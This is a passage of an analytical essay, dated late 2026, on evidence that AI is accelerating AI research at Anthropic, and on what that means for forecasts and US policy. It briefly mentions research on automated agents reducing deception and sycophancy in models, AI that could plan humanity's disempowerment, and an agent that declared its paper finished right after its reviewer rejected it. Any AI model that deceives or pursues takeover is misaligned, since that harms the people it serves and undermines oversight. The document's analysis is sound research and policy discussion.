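Including unreleased models also raises the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could date each one by when it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make this harder to believe.

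Anthropic's figures were similar. In a public report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company considered it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

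### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR tentatively attributes to AI about 80% of the acceleration in AI progress still under way in October 2026. If progress used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 2, it would run at about 1.2 without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

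Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was speeding up their research. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding an idea could take a day or two, but that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited later than OpenAI from using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason. The leading scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, mostly because of OpenAI, which had started using this method. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, about a year apart, and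 nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to help much.

This explanation fits METR's view that other factors were important at the start. Epoch AI also attributed the acceleration it found in April 2026 to reasoning models. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't count against this explanation, because OpenAI's lasted too. But a new training method could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could then have sustained it, which is roughly what METR believes. If AI assistance is now the main cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time, since its researchers have comparable agents. If the training method is the cause, both companies should keep to their present pace until something else changes.

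The 80% figure also depends on how one counts experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

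$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}.$$

Quadrupling both labour and experiment compute makes progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. As a rough illustration, if AI labour and the extra compute it encouraged together caused 80% of the acceleration, splitting the credit between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents would give AI labour 44%.

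AI should get credit for the extra compute if the question is what would have happened without AI, since the company might not have bought it otherwise. But the extra compute should be left out when asking whether progress could keep getting faster on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's way of counting is therefore the right one for questions about self-sustaining acceleration, although it relies on what Anthropic had a reason to do, not on published figures for its experiment compute.

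### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and how much a conclusion depended on it. A table in METR's assessment lists what the team saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

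The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. Anyone can look for a change of pace in the public scores of Anthropic's released models, but METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are largely hidden, as is its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR says outsiders must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous.

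There are reasons to trust METR's judgement. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and according to Mowshowitz its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not confirming what they already believed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of the conclusions matched his own, but he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

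Other details are less reassuring. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

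### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts by assuming that METR's central estimate is right, that AI caused most of the acceleration, and that the index is a fair measure of effective compute. Suppose software efficiency used to grow at rate $g_s$ and training compute at rate $g_c$. Effective compute then grew at $g_s + g_c$. If this total doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth, and must speed up by a factor of

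$$\frac{2(g_s + g_c) - g_c}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

The factor is 3 if software and training compute previously grew at the same rate, and 2.5 if software grew twice as fast as compute. Cotra estimates roughly 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

To convert faster software progress into a gain in labour productivity, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, that either can partly make up for a shortage of the other, and that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast requires labour to be four to nine times as productive.

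Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find as software improves. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements than they otherwise would have, and need more labour to maintain that pace. This takes the estimate to about ten, although Cotra says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

The earlier growth model shows roughly how large this last correction could be. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency was on track to triple in a year, but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. It is now about 2.3 times what it would have been. The required labour speed-up then rises from about 6 to about 10 if ideas get harder to find fairly slowly ($c = 0.3$), or to about 20 if they get harder to find quickly ($c = 0.7$).

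Other assumptions matter even more. The figures below are illustrative and leave out the correction for ideas getting harder to find. The first row assumes that AI has doubled overall progress, that software and training compute used to grow equally fast, and that labour and experiment compute have equal weight.

| Assumptions | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|
| As described above | 9 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 7.4 times |
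| Labour has a weight of one-third | 27 times |
| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 6.8 times |
| AI caused 50% of the acceleration | 4 times |
| Experiment compute grew as much as labour | 3 times |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI caused half the increase | 2 times |

Cotra correctly argues that a modest change in overall progress can hide a much larger change in how fast researchers work. But the figure of ten depends on several uncertain steps, and plausible inputs give anything from about 2 to well over 20. The assumption about experiment compute is the most doubtful, because companies that expect returns from research have a strong incentive to buy more compute.

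Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they think, talk, read and write ten times as fast. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate work and need to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the same quantity as a choice, in which AI gives a fourfold speed-up if a company would be indifferent between keeping the AI and having technical staff who work four hours for every hour that passes, without any AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought in April 2026 that Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached even a fourfold speed-up.

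### Do researchers really work ten times as fast?

Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the most capable internal model made their own work, and the average was about 12 times. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The agreement also supports the estimate less than it seems to, because working faster on a task is not the same as producing more of value.

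In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Respondents to one version estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. If Anthropic's employees confused speed with value to the same degree, their figure of 12 would fall to between 6 and 8. They also have better models than most people, so a figure higher than the survey's is plausible.

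The amount of code written is a more objective measure, but it is misleading. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per person each day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers' total output has more than doubled, under standard economic assumptions and if the code's quality and wordiness haven't changed. Other METR staff disagree, and the assumption about the code is hard to accept without evidence, since AI can easily write more lines to do the same job.

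Studies of programmers outside AI research show why the amount of code is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply bad, but the order may have encouraged developers to split their work into smaller changes.

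The gains look much smaller later in the process. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. As a rough illustration, these figures would fit if coding made up 36% of the work on a release and the rest went no faster. In that case, even instantaneous coding could increase releases by only 56% unless design, testing and review also sped up.

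The gains could be larger in AI research than in ordinary software, because a new training method does not have to attract customers and a researcher can run an experiment to see whether it helped. But research has its own slow stages, including waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

The cleanest evidence on speed comes from a small experiment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be the result of better researchers choosing the better model.

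This figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would work without AI. Four successive improvements of this size would multiply to about ten, so a tenfold total on tasks like this one is conceivable. But a script's running time is unusually easy to measure, and METR describes the experiment as a pilot.

### Better at finding answers than at choosing questions

AI agents have also done well at whole research projects with a measurable goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents tried to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small, freely available models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

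Someone had already done part of the work by defining each fault and deciding how to measure it. Agents can then try many ideas and keep whichever scores best, so they don't need good judgement about which idea will work. This is an advance because much of AI research consists of improving a known measure, such as a model's error rate or training cost. But the result doesn't show that agents could have identified which ten faults were worth studying.

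Models do much worse at judging research before it is done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it.

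The rerun mainly shows that models' large gains elsewhere during the autumn didn't visibly improve their judgement of research. Newer models haven't necessarily become worse at this. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would often score five points above or below 50%, so the original 60% was only weak evidence of skill. The gap between 60% and 77% is much less likely to be luck. Even human experts disagree about nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a perfect score would be an unreasonable standard.

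Poor judgement matters less when experiments are cheap, because a company can test competing proposals. When each test requires a large training run, choosing the wrong proposal wastes months and a lot of money. People still make most of these choices at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

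Another way to look for an acceleration is to count discoveries instead of asking researchers how productive they feel. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, does this using public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. METR has also sorted human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check public records, but they are less useful for measuring AI research because companies keep their most valuable algorithms secret. A company that finds twice as many may publish no more than before. The August study also came too early to include the mathematical results of October and November.

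### What researchers expected, and a critic's reply

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's acceleration began. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. One professor expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove the humans.

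They disagreed about what would happen after that. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. This could be because company researchers see stronger systems, or because people who expect such growth are more likely to join those companies. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

The sample is also unlikely to represent the field. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The organisers found some through papers and workshops about self-improving AI and others through personal contacts. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many held each view.

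Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep AI capable of research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping it internal was to avoid helping competitors. In ten interviews, researchers also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which a company might prefer to use for its own research rather than for customers. METR's estimate for Anthropic changed when METR included unreleased models, so people who can see only public products may already be underestimating the pace.

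In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that many observers have read too much into METR's result. In Salvaggio's view, much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and benchmarks reward the same kind of task, so better scores don't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. As evidence, Salvaggio cites the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents wrote weak papers because they did not abandon failing plans. Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed next to its own speaker, because copies of one model, trained on the same data, may repeat one another until nothing new enters the loop.

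Salvaggio is right about the benchmarks. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says that the connection to wider abilities is uncertain. But Salvaggio's argument is weaker evidence about the present acceleration than about full automation. At Anthropic the loop isn't closed, because people choose the problems and notice when an approach has failed, while AI makes their experiments quicker to run. This can speed up progress a great deal even if agents would produce poor research by themselves. The microphone comparison describes a possible failure, but new experimental results also enter the loop, and a failed experiment can correct an idea that every copy of a model shares.

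Salvaggio also describes METR's assessment as "commissioned by Anthropic", which could suggest that Anthropic paid for it, but METR received no payment. There is still reason for caution, because Anthropic arranged the access and controlled the redactions shortly before it first sold shares to the public.

### Will the speed-up grow?

METR measured a rise in benchmark scores and inferred how much AI contributed to it, partly from evidence that outsiders can't see. Cotra's tenfold figure is inferred from both the measured rise and METR's estimate of AI's contribution. Neither METR's estimate nor Cotra's figure shows whether research will be even faster a year from now.

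In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier dates for fully automated research, because AI was better at research, and improving faster, than expected. Davidson updated only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power.

A doubling that came mainly from better labour would rule out the most pessimistic views, under which extra researchers add almost nothing without more experiment compute. But if Anthropic's experiment compute also grew quickly, as Tadepalli suspects, the doubling is much weaker evidence against such a bottleneck. Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck somewhat later. He adds that if progress depends heavily on algorithms that help only in larger models, it might be much slower when training compute is held fixed.

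*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it looked. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over, and the results on research judgement give some reason to doubt that.

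Another year of data may not settle the question. The table below shows how much progress Anthropic would make in three illustrative cases, measured in years of progress at its old speed. All three start at twice that speed.

| What happens to the speed | Progress after one year | Progress after two years |
|---|---|---|
| It falls back to the old speed over the first year, then stays there | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
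| It stays at twice the old speed | 2 years | 4 years |
| It doubles every year | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |

METR's estimates for the past year range from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wider than the difference between steady and accelerating progress after one year. If progress is accelerating, it would be eight times as fast as before by the time the difference is unmistakable.

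## How do the answers depend on one another?

Measuring acceleration directly may take years, but evidence about reasoning limits and human-likeness also bears on it. Forecasters who estimate a probability for each of the three answers separately and multiply them leave most of that evidence unused, because learning one answer changes the odds of the others.

### What multiplying gets wrong

Take an illustrative forecast for the next ten years. Current methods have a 60% chance of reaching human-level reasoning on open-ended tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration has a 50% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they do not. Its overall chance is

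$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

Someone who knew only the two totals, 60% and 34%, and multiplied them would get every combination wrong.

| Outcome | Correct chance | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice and progress accelerates | 30% | 20% |
| Current methods suffice, no acceleration | 30% | 40% |
| Current methods fall short, but progress accelerates | 4% | 14% |
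| Current methods fall short, no acceleration | 36% | 26% |

Multiplying makes the mixed outcomes look too likely, and it understates the chance that both things happen or that neither does.

The tree also shows how evidence of acceleration would change the chance that current methods suffice. Acceleration occurs in 34 of 100 cases, and current methods suffice in 30 of those 34. Observing acceleration would therefore raise the chance that they suffice from 60% to about 88%, while ten years without it would lower that chance to 45%. The doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't justify the increase to 88%, because nobody has shown that the speedup sustains itself.

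The strength of the link between the two questions depends heavily on the 10% chance that AI sets off acceleration even if it is weak at open-ended work. If that chance were 40%, the overall chance of acceleration would rise to 46%, and seeing acceleration would raise the probability that AI is good at open-ended work from 60% to only 65%. If it were 50%, the two questions would be independent.

### Weak judgement could stall self-improvement

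There is more reason to expect acceleration if AI can do open-ended work, mainly because research needs judgement. When the compute for experiments is fixed, a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and models were compared with the best human attempt on each task. A model that matched that attempt's score with half the computing time got a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December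 2025 and every 3 months after that.

A multiplier of this kind fits easily into the earlier growth model, where $A$ is software efficiency, $a$ is the weight on labour, and $b$ and $c$ are the returns to research effort and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If judgement improves in proportion to $A^{\tau}$ and multiplies experiment compute, then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\,b\,(a + (1-a)\tau)\, -\, c}.$$

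With $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.7$, progress slows down if judgement stays the same. It speeds up if $\tau$ is above 0.4, meaning each doubling of software efficiency improves judgement by at least 32%.

We can roughly estimate $\tau$ by assuming that judgement depends on effective compute, which grows tenfold a year. The trend before December 2025 then gives about 0.26, and the later trend gives 1.2. Even if effective compute has recently grown a hundredfold a year, the later figure is 0.6. On these assumptions, the change in this one ability is enough to make progress accelerate instead of slow.

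Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The chance that better judgement alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations, and their own results give several reasons for caution:

- The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models were reaching a good result much sooner without getting correspondingly further.
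- The tasks came with a quick, clean score. On four of them, hiding the scoring method cut the multiplier by roughly half, though four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant.
- The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.
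- Somebody else had chosen the problem.

They also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component missing from the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours of work on a well-defined task may not require invention.

So AI systems' judgement is improving fast on tasks that have a score, but there is much less evidence about their judgement in choosing problems. Sceptics discussed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argue that an intelligence explosion would depend on this missing ability. The survey adds that their arguments still allow for limited self-improvement directed by people. If people keep choosing the problems, progress could still become much faster, until their choices limit it. Kirgis and colleagues likewise allow that the open-ended skills their agents lacked may not be necessary for faster AI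 research. Weak judgement in choosing problems is therefore a better argument against self-sustaining acceleration than against fast progress.

### Could AI find the methods that replace it?

Suppose current methods do hit a ceiling on open-ended work. Many people conclude that human-level AI must then be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that something will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the usual version, the chance that a situation $t$ years old lasts at least $x$ more years is

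$$\frac{t}{t+x}.$$

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander expects developers to use such an advance quickly, because they spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large data centres now exist.

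The numbers depend heavily on how far back researchers would have to go. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning in steps (2024) and the multi-layer network (1967). Counting from 2024 puts the 25% point at eight months, while counting from 1967 puts it at about twenty years. An advance as important as the transformer might also fail to supply whatever current methods lack. If only half of such advances would supply it, the 25% chance within three years becomes roughly one in eight. In a companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander recommends the rule for conditions of true ignorance, and it deserves about as much weight as that implies. It is enough to show that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean being decades away. Gary Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to an earlier Alexander essay, answers the title's question "Probably so", and someone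 could accept that answer and still expect the shift soon.

Alexander's argument works even if people rather than AI make the discovery. AI could make it happen sooner, and Genewein and colleagues point out that systems well short of human level may speed up the research that replaces them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) identifies an obstacle: automated research works best where people have already settled how to represent the problem, how to evaluate answers and what counts as success. A new paradigm may change all three.

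But part of the search for a better learning method is unusually easy to check. A program can measure whether a small model learns more from the same data, or keeps old skills while it learns new ones. An AI system that is good only at verifiable tasks could test thousands of candidates this way. It might discard the right one, though, because some methods, like the transformer, show their full advantage only in large training runs, and small tests tend to undervalue them. Deciding which unimpressive results deserve a larger test again takes judgement. Because such a system could still do part of the search, the tree's 10% chance of acceleration without open-ended ability may be somewhat low, and anything from 10% to 25% seems defensible.

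In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, Steven Byrnes disagrees with nearly everyone else here, arguing that language models will never scale to superintelligence. Byrnes expects people to find the next paradigm, a learning algorithm more like the brain's, with language models as one more research tool. Once that algorithm does anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 more person-years of research and to arrive within two years. Progress would be extremely fast even without any help from AI, because the remaining work is easy. In the tree, this future counts as "current methods fall short, no acceleration", which most people would read as the slow outcome.

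A commenter on the essay objects that an early, inefficient version of the new algorithm would come first and that developers would combine it with language models, so progress would look more continuous. The commenter cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, and estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Byrnes answers that mixing in imitation of people would hinder a brain-like learner. Nobody has built such a learner, so there is little evidence either way, but the commenter seems right that most technologies work badly before they work well.

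To explain why a simple insight might stay hidden despite huge rewards, Byrnes cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. That makes it harder to class language models with code libraries, although a proof is far easier to check than a new paradigm.

### Where human-likeness comes in

People who solve hard technical problems can usually also tell when a plan is failing. If AI systems reach their answers by human-like steps, their success on verifiable tasks is better evidence that they will also become good at open-ended tasks such as judging a plan. If they use quite different steps, they could remain much better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones.

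Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the steps are human-like, and that current methods have an 80% chance of sufficing if they are and a 40% chance if they are not. The average is still 60%. If human-likeness affects acceleration only through reasoning, learning that the steps are human-like would raise the chance of acceleration from 34% to 42%, and learning that they are not would lower it to 26%. The effect is fairly weak because it depends on another uncertain answer, whether current methods suffice.

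Resemblance to people can also make a system perform worse. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected it. The researchers suspect that agents trained on human writing misjudge what they can do in a few hours, which is long enough for an agent to revise a paper hundreds of times. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its $3,000 model budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused, so a human sense of time can't explain every failure to manage resources.

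Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version of this worry, the "abstraction barrier". Systems trained on human concepts may be good at recombining them but unable to form new ones from raw experience. They suggest that a model trained only on writing from before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. A system with this limit could perform at human level on most work but be unable to find a new paradigm. The new ideas in AI's 2026 proofs are evidence against a strict barrier, at least in mathematics, where a system can test an idea without physical experiments.

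Self-improvement could in turn make systems less human-like. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which one generation's output becomes the next generation's training data. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way. If the output is text written by language models, it would probably preserve many human patterns, because those models learned from people. But repeatedly selecting outputs by whether they work does nothing to preserve those patterns.

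Faster progress would also make it harder to track changes in how human-like AI is. If a new generation arrived every three months, a six-month study of how a model reasons would describe a system two generations out of date. A forecast about human-likeness therefore needs to specify a date, and the right answer depends partly on how fast AI is improving itself.

### Which observation would move all three answers?

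The most informative single observation would be an AI system inventing a better way to train AI, with no human help beyond the general aim, and developers then adopting that method for their largest models. The system would have to choose a promising question, abandon failed approaches and recognise a good result before seeing the final score. That would be strong evidence that current methods can do open-ended work. It would raise the chance of acceleration in both branches of the tree, because even if current methods had a ceiling, a system built with them would have found a way past it. Researchers could also use the logs and internal traces to see how far the system's steps resembled a human researcher's, which would change the answer on human-likeness in a direction nobody can predict.

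By contrast, a good experiment on computing power could change only the forecast for acceleration. A company could give some of its research teams far more AI labour while holding every team's experiment compute fixed. If the extra labour made almost no difference, forecasters might cut the chance of acceleration to 10%, whether or not current methods suffice. The chance that current methods suffice would stay at 60%. Ten years without acceleration, and with no explanation for it, would have lowered that chance to 45%. But a shortage of experiment compute would explain the lack of acceleration without implying anything about how well AI can reason.

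## Which answers would change which policies?

A government should pay for an experiment on computing power only if the result could change its policies. Some AI policies make sense whatever the result, while others depend almost entirely on it.

The table covers seven policies in force or under discussion in the United States. An answer reverses the choice if a reasonable official would support the policy given one answer and oppose it given the other.

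| Policy | Can current methods reach human-level reasoning? | Do AI systems think in human-like ways? | Will progress keep accelerating by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Reverses the choice only if the answers here and on acceleration are both no | Little effect | Reverses the choice only if the answers here and on reasoning are both no |
| Ban only recursive self-improvement | Little effect | Little effect | Reverses the choice |
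| Rules triggered by training compute | Little effect | Little effect | A yes makes any fixed threshold go out of date sooner |
| Chip export controls | A yes raises the stakes | Little effect | Could reverse the choice |
| Reporting and audit laws | Little effect | Changes how auditors work | Changes how often they should look |
| Support for displaced workers | Reverses the choice between retraining and income support | Little effect | Changes how soon workers need it |
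| Societal resilience | Little effect | Changes which defences work | Changes whether resilience is enough |

### The bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and reviews in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

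This definition starts at human level, far below what most researchers mean by superintelligence. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing systems even after the pause ends, whether or not current methods can reach human level.

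The case for such a broad ban is weakest if current methods fall short of human-level reasoning and progress doesn't accelerate. That combination had a 36% chance in the joint tree. If we learned only that progress won't accelerate, there would still be a 45% chance that current methods reach human-level reasoning through ordinary, human-led research.

The case for a narrower ban depends much more on the acceleration question. In November, Casar told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna also plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. If AI's contribution can't sustain acceleration, such a ban would mostly deprive companies of a useful research tool. If it can, the ban would target the right danger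 and sacrifice far less than stopping all advanced development.

The ban's scope is hard to define. According to *Reason*, the Sanders–Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer met the same problem in October, in a working group that tried to list when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. He recalls that the members soon realised they had to be clearer about what they meant (Conitzer 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). If the term covers any process that AI greatly speeds up while people still do some steps, it seems to describe what companies do today. If it covers only research without people, a company could comply by having a few employees approve work they no longer understand.

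Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants speed limits that prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Limiting only "full" self-improvement avoids banning current practice, but it doesn't solve the problem of employees who approve whatever the AI proposes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

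Answering the acceleration question wouldn't settle this dispute, because both sides already take self-improvement seriously enough to want limits on it. They disagree about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, and about how much can be done without China. Anyone choosing between their proposals may do better to investigate those questions.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

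A training-compute threshold is a number of calculations above which a developer must report a training run, accept monitoring or, under some proposals, stop. A regulator can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Barnett (2025) describes controlling computing power as a central way to govern AI, but adds that capabilities can also rise through more efficient algorithms. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time because the same number of calculations produces a more capable model every year.

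In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shows how large this weakness has become. He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. According to a Chinese news report on the disclosure, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic had called that figure a starting point for regulation when it supported California's safety law. Since June, the company has recommended $10^{25}$.

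How long would the lower threshold last? If algorithms become $g$ times as efficient each year, a model that takes $C$ operations to train today will take $C/g^t$ after $t$ years. The time until the same ability needs only a tenth of the compute is

$$t = \frac{\log 10}{\log g}.$$

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year, which makes $t$ about 15 months. At the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues use, $t$ is about 25 months. If AI doubled the sixfold growth rate, so that efficiency rose 36-fold a year, $t$ would be less than 8 months. Lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$ therefore offsets roughly one or two years of progress, and each further cut covers more small developers and universities.

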